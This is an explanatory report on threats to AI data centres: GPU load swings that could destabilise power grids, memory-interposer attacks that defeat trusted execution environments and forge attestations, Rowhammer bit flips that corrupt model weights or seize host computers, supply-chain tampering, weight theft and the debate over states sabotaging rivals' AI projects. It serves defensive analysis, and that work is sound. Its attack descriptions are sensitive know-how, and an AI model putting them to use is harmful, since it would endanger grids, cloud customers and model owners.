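These numbers are poor forecasts for a real grid. Both models already contained unstable patterns, in which a small disturbance would grow even without any data centres, and grid operators work hard to avoid this. Ko and Zhu also assumed that the sites did nothing to smooth their power use. The study provides better evidence of which factors worsen oscillations than of how large the oscillations would be.

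However, real data centres can cause oscillations. Alexakis and colleagues cite a sustained oscillation from a data centre on the network of Dominion Energy, Virginia's main electricity company.

### When Virginia's data centres disconnected

The best-documented disturbances by data centres did not involve resonance. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line in Dominion's area. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the official report by NERC, which sets North American grid reliability standards. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

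About 1,500 MW of data centre load then moved to backup power. The data centres' own equipment, not the electricity company, disconnected them from the grid to protect the servers, as it was designed to do. Equipment at some sites counts voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keeps the site on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

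The sudden drop in demand raised the grid frequency to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage to 7 per cent above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC found that neither rise had threatened the grid, but warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations and not for the loss of so much demand.

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports a similar loss in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. The July fault caused 2,970 MW of data centre load to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Overall, PJM's demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8 per cent. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

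Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, attributes these losses to companies copying the same designs from site to site. Thousands of nearly identical devices then respond to a voltage dip in the same way, which makes the dip a common-cause failure for the grid. Each data centre keeps running, so its operator may not notice the problem. Sabotage of a power line could set off the same reaction, because the equipment responds to a dip whatever its cause.

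### Using rented GPUs against a local grid

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how a paying customer of a cloud company could disturb a local grid that gets much of its power from solar panels. The attacker rents many GPUs in one place and runs permitted programs that make their power use change very rapidly, which requires no break-in or special access. The solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and can amplify some rapid disturbances.

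Servers tend to draw constant power, so when the voltage falls they take more current, which can pull the voltage down further. Ji and colleagues found nearly constant power use in a server room with about 100 GPUs. When they varied the supply between 225 and 195 volts, power use changed by only about 1 per cent. Drawing the same power at 195 volts takes about 15 per cent more current than at 225 volts.

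They also showed that ordinary programs could produce rapid power changes on six GPU models. They then built an 8 kW test grid with solar equipment, household appliances and three workstations containing six GPUs. The attack distorted the current and increased the voltage ripple inside the UPS from 0.45 to 2.82 per cent, above the recommended limit.

The most alarming results come from simulations. In a 1 MW local grid with 90 per cent of its power from solar and similar sources, 1,000 GPUs raised the distortion of the current to 46.8 per cent, compared with a guideline of 13 per cent. Distortion measures the strength of unwanted higher-frequency currents relative to the normal alternating current. At this level, they would raise the total current by about 10 per cent and the heat produced in a simple cable by about 22 per cent. Protective equipment might then shut down the servers the attacker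 had rented, along with those of other customers.

The damping ratio in the same simulation fell to −0.27. A negative ratio means a small swing grows on its own, so the system is unstable and the resonance formula no longer applies. Ji and colleagues also simulated a European transmission network, in which a disturbance equal to 2 per cent of demand started a chain of failures that cut off about 81 per cent of it.

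These simulations assume that all the GPUs change their power use at exactly the same time. Ji and colleagues describe this as a worst case and calculate that timing errors would weaken the attack, although using more GPUs could partly make up for this. The European result is the least convincing. PJM lost 3.8 per cent of its demand in July 2026 without a cascade of failures. The comparison is imperfect, because PJM belongs to a much larger grid and the disturbance was of a different kind, but it shows that a large network can survive a disturbance of a few per cent.

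Alexakis and colleagues also object that a data centre's power electronics largely absorb such fast changes before they reach the wider grid. Ji and colleagues' own measurements partly support this. The servers' power supplies removed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned some of the disturbance into slower distortion that reached the test grid. The danger is therefore most plausible where a large data centre shares a small grid with many solar inverters.

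As a defence, Ji and colleagues propose monitoring for coordinated GPU activity and installing batteries, capacitors and filters. They did not test this equipment, but they did test a simple detector. It performed poorly with the power readings that cloud companies normally collect and much better with readings from dedicated electrical sensors.

### Using rented GPUs against a regional grid

The attacker in *Rented Oscillations* also rents computers, but creates slower swings that pass through the power electronics. Cloud companies limit how much one customer can rent. Alexakis and colleagues assume that the attacker gets around this limit with false identities and stolen payment details, then runs many inefficient training jobs in sync. Each job looks like ordinary training by a careless customer.

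Researchers tested part of the idea, with permission, on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. Its GPUs were unavailable, so they varied the load on several of its ordinary processor nodes. At a laboratory about a kilometre away, supplied by the same substation, the voltage swung by 0.2 volts. This is less than 0.2 per cent of normal mains voltage and would do no harm, but it shows that a coordinated computing load can have a measurable effect outside its own building.

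For a larger test, the researchers connected 20 servers, with a total power of about 9 kW, to a real-time simulation of the Saudi Arabian grid. They scaled up the measured load to represent a 1 GW data centre, more than 100,000 times the power of the real machines. The attacker controlled every server. When the jobs synchronised, the simulated demand swung between about 0.7 and 1.4 GW, a range that includes brief surges from the power supplies.

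Another simulation suggests that the textbook formula may underestimate the effect of a large swing. Generators have automatic controls that counteract oscillations, but only up to a limit. In a standard test grid, a data centre's swings pushed the controls to their limits, and one generator's peak response was about nine times what a calculation for small disturbances had predicted. The researchers had reduced that generator's inertia to make the effect easier to see, so the factor of nine does not apply to grids in general.

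Their defence changes when the jobs run. If two equal jobs have the same rhythm, delaying one by half a cycle makes it draw more power while the other draws less. The operator identifies the jobs that contribute most to the swing, slows some of them slightly so that all share a rhythm, and then staggers them. In the Saudi test, this reduced the typical size of the demand oscillation from 199 to 31 MW and of the frequency oscillation at one generator from 0.067 to 0.020 Hz.

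The method works whether the jobs are malicious or just badly timed, so the operator doesn't need to prove intent. It identified the right machines in a simulated site with 5,040 groups of servers, ranking all 3,455 groups that ran the three largest jobs above the rest. In another test, with two data centres in different cities, it reduced computing output by about 3 per cent.

The method's main weakness is that the operator must control the timing of customers' work. Irregular jobs also drift out of alignment. The method kept its full effect when their timing varied by up to 3 per cent, but at 10 per cent it removed only 40 to 50 per cent of the oscillation's energy. A site that devotes all its GPUs to one training run has no other large job to offset that run's oscillation.

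### Combining AI requests with tampered inverters

A third attack combines computing demand with a more conventional cyber attack. In *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026), Yu, Zhen and colleagues study a data centre on a microgrid, a small local grid with its own solar panels and batteries. The attacker sends unusually computation-heavy requests to an AI service. The attacker has also broken into the system that controls the solar inverters and can make small changes to their settings.

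Yu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, using electrical measurements from a university data centre and public data on solar generation. In the most dangerous cases they list, the data centre drew only about 20 to 25 kW, less than a single modern AI rack draws.

The two halves of the attack could destabilise the simulated microgrid at some times, but only when combined. In the most closely examined example, a small disturbance would at first have doubled about every second. In another simulation, the frequency of the 50 Hz microgrid swung between 37.80 and 61.35 Hz. Real inverters would normally disconnect well before the frequency fell that far, so the attack would more likely cut off the solar power and leave the data centre relying on its batteries and the main grid.

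The timing also had to be right. Yu and colleagues checked every minute of a five-day period, allowing for errors in the solar forecast and in the data centre's response to the requests. An attack was possible under at least one plausible combination of conditions in 66 per cent of those minutes. But it was possible under at least 90 per cent of the plausible conditions, weighted by likelihood, in only 41 of the 7,200 minutes (0.57 per cent).

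They suggest that operators could concentrate their monitoring on high-risk periods, but they did not build or test a defence. A simpler defence would be to keep intruders out of the inverter settings. If requests alone cannot destabilise the microgrid, as their results suggest, this would stop the attack, at least within the limits they simulated. Getting into those settings is also the harder step for the attacker, since anyone can send requests to a public AI service.

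### Smoothing the load

Data centre operators already have several ways to reduce power swings, mainly because accidental swings cause problems for their own equipment and the grid.

| Method | How it reduces swings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacitors or batteries in the rack** | Supply power during a peak and recharge during a trough | Hold too little energy for changes lasting minutes |
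| **Large batteries for the whole site** | Cover changes lasting minutes | Leave the swings inside the building |
| **Smoothing by the GPU** | Slows the rise and fall of power and sets a minimum level | Wastes energy when the chip has no useful work |
| **Power caps** | Limit the highest power that machines may draw | Do not fill in the troughs |
| **Staggered jobs** | Make one job's peaks coincide with another's troughs | Cannot smooth one very large job |

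*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes rack storage as technically mature, although it adds electrical parts to the rack that can fail. The rack design in *EasyRider* spreads millisecond changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more, which would remove most of a swing that repeats every few seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype that kept the rate of change in power draw within a set range while powering a real training job. The prototype needs no change to the software, so a malicious customer could not switch it off by altering a program.

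The prototype's parts cost $3,500. At that price, equipping 1 GW of servers would cost $350 million, less than 1 per cent of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a frontier site of that size. Installation and maintenance would add to the cost, but mass production would probably lower the price of the parts.

Using the GPUs themselves to smooth power demand requires less new equipment. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes an NVIDIA feature that controls how quickly power rises, and a "power burner" mode that keeps chips drawing power without computing as a job ends, so that the load falls gradually. These controls protect against a hostile customer only if the operator enforces them and customers can't turn them off.

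Power caps are meant to keep circuit breakers from tripping. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes Dimmer, a company's system that slightly slows the GPUs when their power use approaches the limit of the local power equipment. Dimmer averages its measurements over several seconds to avoid reacting to brief surges. This works well for protecting against tripped breakers, but such a system could miss a rapid swing in power use if the average stays below the limit.

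Ko and Zhu compared smoothing the load with strengthening the grid. In their north-eastern model, they cut the fluctuations at the data centres by 50 to 90 per cent, and separately raised the generators' damping by 20 to 80 per cent. Reducing the fluctuations worked considerably better. The extra damping was spread over generators far from the data centres, so much of it had little effect where the swings began.

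### What grid rules require

Companies may not pay for smoothing that mostly benefits the grid, so network operators have begun to require it. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed connection requirements that would limit the size of repeated swings according to how fast they are. Other rules limit how quickly a site may change its demand. Song and colleagues found a limit of 10 MW a minute in Alberta, Canada, and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. Under Alberta's limit, the 28 MW drop in *EasyRider*'s example would have to take nearly three minutes instead of a few milliseconds.

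Ride-through rules address the problem seen in Virginia by requiring a site to stay connected during a brief voltage dip. Song and colleagues compared nine network operators. Five applied such a rule to large loads, one was planning to, and the other three, including PJM, had none. Texas, which has its own grid, brought new requirements into force on 1 August 2026.

Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027. NERC's draft would cover many sites with a connected load of 20 MW or more, including sites much smaller than the largest AI campuses. Older sites may find it difficult to comply. An AWS engineer warns in Power Magazine that some existing equipment cannot ride through voltage dips, and that changing a site's design can take years.

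Rules of this kind also help against deliberate attacks. They apply to the power a site draws, whatever the reason, so an operator would have to control power swings whether a customer caused them deliberately or through inefficiency.

### From the laboratory to a real grid

To make a laboratory attack work on a real grid, an attacker would first need enough computing power in the right area. In *EasyRider*'s example, each GPU changes its power use by 560 watts, so a swing of 100 MW would take about 180,000 GPUs. Renting that many without attracting attention would be very difficult. The developer of a large AI model may already run that many in sync, so an accident at a frontier site is more plausible than an attack by its customers.

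The machines would also have to stay in step and close to a natural frequency of the grid, which changes as power stations start and stop and as demand varies. Damping would have to be weak at the same time. The swings would then have to continue long enough to build up, without the operator noticing them or protective equipment cutting off the servers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect depends on smoothing and on the share of the load an attacker controls. Suppose an attacker rents 5 per cent of a 400 MW data centre and makes that share of the load swing by 80 per cent, or 16 MW. If smoothing removes 90 per cent of the swing, 1.6 MW reaches the grid. Perfect resonance at 5 per cent damping would amplify this ten times, giving it the effect of a slow 16 MW change, which would barely affect a large grid. An attacker who controlled the whole site and faced no smoothing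 would have 200 times the effect, equivalent to 3,200 MW. This is close to the load that PJM lost in July 2026, but it would be a repeated swing rather than a single drop.

The laboratory experiments leave the middle of this range largely untested. Multiplying the behaviour of 20 servers by more than 100,000 assumes that a large site would respond in the same way, although it has many thousands of power supplies, its own filters and often several kinds of energy storage. A better test would measure power at the grid connection of a full-size AI data centre while its operator ran synchronised jobs, starting with small ones. It would compare the power swings with the smoothing equipment on and off. The grid operator would have to take part, to measure the effect on nearby generators and to stop the test if the swings began to grow.

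## How physical access and hardware faults defeat software protections

A company that runs its AI model on rented servers can keep out remote intruders with encryption and access controls, but whoever controls the building can still open the machines. Since 2025, researchers have defeated the main hardware protections against someone with that access, using devices that cost less than $1,000. They have also exploited memory faults in some GPUs to corrupt AI models and steal data, which requires no physical access.

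### What the protections promise

Encryption protects files on a disk and data crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. Memory encryption reduces this exposure by encrypting data before it leaves the processor for the main memory, which sits on separate modules, and decrypting it when it returns. A thief who removes a module or records the signals travelling to it should get nothing readable.

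A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The owner's operating system can start and stop the work inside but can't read the data. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a TEE, one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data.

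Remote attestation lets a customer check a machine before trusting it. The processor records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. An AI company could therefore keep its model's weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a server that passes the check.

NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs extend this arrangement to AI computation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they encrypt their links to the processor and to each other, and the customer checks signed reports from the processor and the GPUs. This should protect the model's weights, its answers and users' questions.

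Some gaps remain even if everything works as designed. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, behind access controls, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. That memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so tapping it would be much harder than tapping a memory module in a slot. Several customers can share the connections between GPUs on NVIDIA's Blackwell B300 servers, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that they can't yet verify the software that directs the traffic.

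### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

| Attack | Memory type | What the device did | Protections defeated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | DDR4 | Made two addresses lead to the same data | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
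| **WireTap** | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted data | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 |
| **TEE.fail** | DDR5, the newer standard | Recorded encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* device from second-hand equipment, although earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

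The attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, as long as the key stays the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated data without decrypting it. Suppose a program signs a document by repeatedly looking up one of 32 known values. An observer who has already seen the encrypted form of each value can tell which one the program looks up. Each lookup reveals five bits of the secret key, so 52 lookups would reveal a whole 256-bit key.

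The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key this way from a machine with fully trusted status. TEE.fail did the same for TDX. Chuang and colleagues could then sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software outside any TEE while passing the customer's checks. The deception worked because the customer's trust in the GPU depended partly on the processor's report, which the researchers could forge. It did not break the security of the GPU itself.

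### Who could carry out such an attack

An attacker needs time alone with the server, and usually has to shut it down to fit the device. TEE.fail also modified the server's operating system so that the target secrets passed through the monitored memory module. A burglar would struggle to do this unnoticed. It would be much easier for the server's owner, a technician with administrative rights or a government that controls the site, and TEEs are supposed to protect customers from these people.

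An attacker can forge attestations without entering a data centre, by buying a suitable server, extracting its key at home and using the key to impersonate a trustworthy machine. Chuang and colleagues found this risk most obvious in cryptocurrency networks, where anybody may connect a machine from anywhere if it passes attestation. An AI company would have the same problem if it sent its weights to any server with a valid attestation report. It would avoid this by accepting reports only from a list of known processors.

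### Why the makers have not fixed it

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigations. Intel (2025) pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had stated the limits of its encryption, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. It advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

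These replies are accurate, because both companies had published the exclusion before the attacks. But many customers get less protection than they thought they were buying. According to Chuang and colleagues, makers design server TEEs on the assumption that the data centre's operator provides physical security, while many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

A real fix would require new processors. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the encryption engine in existing chips with an update. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack by encrypting the same data differently each time. But that version could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up the varying encryption in its server chips so that they could protect up to a terabyte.

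Some of Intel's newer server processors have an optional integrity mode that detects tampering with memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter where data goes. The mode would not stop an attacker from recording encrypted data, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processor generations among those affected by the TEE.fail attack.

### Vouching for the building

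Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly tried to establish who controls a machine, because researchers don't expect better encryption soon. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic and proposes that organisations endorse the machines they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover location, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which proposes a way to tie a particular GPU to a place on the network.

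With any of these methods, the customer again has to trust an organisation as well as a chip. This is weaker protection than originally promised, but still useful. A customer who trusts a large cloud company's guards and locks may reasonably use a TEE to protect data from that company's software administrators and from other customers.

Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracted the root secret behind the keys that sign the chip's attestation reports. The chip stores this secret in fuses that can't be rewritten, so an update can block the attack but can't replace a secret that attackers already have.

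Other new security schemes still leave out physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a method for proving properties of a large AI model to an outsider, but excludes attacks that use interposers or swapped GPUs.

### How Rowhammer damages a model

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are packed in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to touch, even if the software has no bugs. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

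Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show a Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card. They tested four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found only eight bits that would flip.

Changing a single bit was enough to ruin an AI model. Researchers tested five image-recognition models whose weights use a common 16-bit format, which stores each number partly as a power of two. Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the others. The most accurate model's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

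The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim and get the right weight into the vulnerable position, which took no more than eight attempts on average. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. The models were small and old by today's standards. A user would notice such a collapse at once. A change that made a model slightly wrong, or wrong only on certain questions, would be harder to detect but would require much more precise control.

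*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to alter the tables that determine which memory a program may reach. This let an attacker read a large language model's weights from the GPU's memory, change the code that models run on, and take full control of the host computer. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also took over the host and found far more bit flips. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 cards tested with GDDR6 memory, the type in the A6000, were vulnerable, while newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 were not.

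### When error correction fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) defeated all these attacks. It stores extra check bits with the data, which on the A6000 let the GPU correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three bits are wrong, it may change the block to another wrong value without warning. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. *GPUHammer* found that ECC reduced speed by 3 to 10 per cent and usable memory by about 6.5 per cent, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

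*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then overcame ECC by producing many more flips. On the A6000 it produced about 114,000 per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer and 16 for GPUHammer. If flips land at random, the number of blocks with two flips rises with the square of the total number of flips. GPUThor's 151-fold increase over GDDRHammer would therefore produce about 22,800 times as many double errors. The measurements fit this rough model. On the most vulnerable card, the A5000, the model predicts about 265 double errors in the memory tested, and the actual count was 306.

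The researchers could test the attack with error correction (ECC) turned on only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards gave them no way to enable it. Uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stopped all work on the card until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. At that rate, an attacker could keep the card out of use for about a quarter of the time. Within 18 hours, an attacker could also make the card report a memory fault that qualifies it for replacement, although the attack had not physically damaged it.

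They then took control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The safest method for the attacker used a triple error that ECC had silently miscorrected, but they found only one of these with ECC on. With the more common double errors, they had about 10 milliseconds before the program stopped. That was enough only if the host had turned off its IOMMU, which limits the parts of the computer's memory a GPU can reach.

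The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers see no complete fix without new hardware. OSG (2026), an American network of research computing centres, says NVIDIA's new guidance from August 2026 advises operators to combine ECC with an active IOMMU, monitor memory errors and review how customers share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence.

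### Are the largest AI sites exposed?

The vulnerable cards are workstation models. The accelerators at the largest AI sites use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU that uses HBM. *GPUHammer* reported no bit flips on an A100 and *GPUThor* reported none on an A30, both of which have HBM.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The GPUs tested are older, and the attack was designed for another type of memory, so a different attack might work. HBM is not immune in principle. In laboratory tests, *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found a related effect in all four HBM2 chips it examined, although the researchers had turned off the regular refresh that normally restores the cells' charge. Newer HBM also has its own error correction, which makes attacks harder but can hide early signs of them.

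Rowhammer mainly threatens smaller customers who share workstation GPUs, and anyone who runs untrusted programs on one. An AI company that rents whole servers for its own work doesn't share its GPUs with other customers, and NVIDIA's confidential mode gives each customer entire GPUs.

### Tampering in supply and repair

An attacker could also alter a server before it arrives. The Hacker News notes that someone could install an interposer while the server is in the supply chain, so that the data centre's own staff would bring it past security.

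Governments have tampered with equipment before it reached the buyer. An internal National Security Agency document, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding surveillance tools and sending it on. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers and radios that Hezbollah had bought, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. That operation required front companies and years of preparation, but it shows that a determined state can tamper with a whole product line without the buyer noticing.

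Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China in breach of export controls. Anyone able to hide a tracker inside a server could probably hide something more harmful.

The best-known allegation of tampering with servers remains unproven. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny spying chips to Supermicro server boards used by Apple, Amazon and others. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. A security researcher later showed that a small added component could tamper with the firmware of a Supermicro management controller, which makes such an attack plausible but doesn't show that it happened. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20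 accelerators. NVIDIA denied this, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

Repairs create similar opportunities because technicians have a legitimate reason to open a machine. In a 2022 experiment, Canadian researchers left specially prepared laptops at ordinary repair shops and found that technicians at six of them looked through the customer's files. Data centre technicians work under much stricter controls, but if a faulty disk leaves the building with readable data on it, that data is easier to steal than data on a working server with a TEE.

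### Model weights in other people's buildings

An AI model's weights take up little storage for their value. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could run it on one server with eight modern GPUs, without spending the billions of dollars that its developer spent on training sites. There is no well-documented case of anyone stealing a leading AI model by physically entering a data centre, so analysts have to judge the risk from what the attacks require.

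Copying a disk is the simplest way to steal a model's weights, but it does not work if the weights are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. Seizing a running server is not much better, because its memory fades once the power is off. Researchers showed in 2008 that ordinary memory can stay readable for seconds or minutes after a power cut, and longer if chilled. However, memory built into a GPU's package is harder to remove and read. Weights are most exposed while the model is running. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted weights from a trusted execution environment (TEE) by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

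In a colocation site, the AI company owns its servers but rents the space, power and cooling from a landlord whose staff may hold keys to the room. The AI company controls the software, so a dishonest guard would still lack the administrative access that the TEE.fail attack needed. When the AI company rents servers from a cloud company, the cloud company controls both the software and the building, so the TEE and its physical weakness matter more.

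A foreign government could be a more capable attacker than either. It may be able to order an operator to admit its technicians and keep the visit secret, and it can hire specialists and prepare for months. A device hidden in a running server could do more harm than a sudden raid, because the owner might continue to send new models to that server. A raid would alert the owner and cut the power.

Keeping copies of a model in many countries makes the service more reliable but theft more likely. Distant copies saved most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf, but every site that runs the model needs the complete weights in its accelerators. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of having them stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, a company with ten sites would have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft that year. After even one theft, the owner can't recall the stolen copy.

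## Whether states would attack rivals' AI data centres

A government that has fallen behind in AI can steal a rival's model to catch up, or damage the rival's data centres to hold it back. Every known military strike on a data centre has taken place in a war that began for other reasons. But some strategists expect states to threaten such attacks in peacetime, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

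### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

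Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them all.
2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project rather than wait.
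3. The sabotage would work, because the project would need enormous data centres that no state can fully protect.
4. A state that races for superintelligence must therefore expect to lose the project, which gives it a reason not to race.

The first premise depends on a small lead becoming a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely, which they call an intelligence recursion. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

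To support the third premise, they point out that no state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers' messages, devices and offices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, subtly degrading a training run or making GPUs fail more often. A state could then openly attack a data centre or its power plant, first with cyber attacks and later with weapons. The highest steps are large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because cyber attacks could do enough damage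 and would be easier to disguise.

However, some covert sabotage would delay a rival only briefly. In Meta's clusters of 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes, and with the company's improved recovery method, each failure stalls the work for about 3 minutes. A saboteur who doubled the failure rate would increase the lost time from a sixth to a third of the total. That would stretch a 100-day training run to 125 days, a delay that would matter only in a very close race. Secretly corrupting the model could do the developer more harm, especially if nobody noticed until training had finished.

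Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this deterrence to remain stable on its own. They want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They model this on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

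### Would the threat deter anyone?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to see. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that progress towards superintelligence gives no such signal. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

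In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, so foreign spies can learn a good deal, and that inspections could reveal more. This is a reasonable defence if states accept inspections. Without inspections, a state might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one.

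Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that there is a clear red line, a point at which a rival would have to act. A country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line. But AI companies already use AI in their research, so a rival would have to judge when the remaining human contribution had become too small. It might also have to decide quickly. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the final stage could last only days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

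An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to defend MAIM. They argue that vague threats can deter, because no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would trigger retaliation. But if such warnings protect the power grid, they probably also protect large data centres and the power plants that supply them. The example therefore supports MAIM's critics at least as much as its defenders, because it suggests that the United States could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

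A commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for RAND, an American research institute, questions whether the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. It argues that a state would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race ahead whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response. They argue that even if one did, the threat would slow it by forcing it to spend money on protection, and a refusal to negotiate or allow inspections would reveal its intentions.

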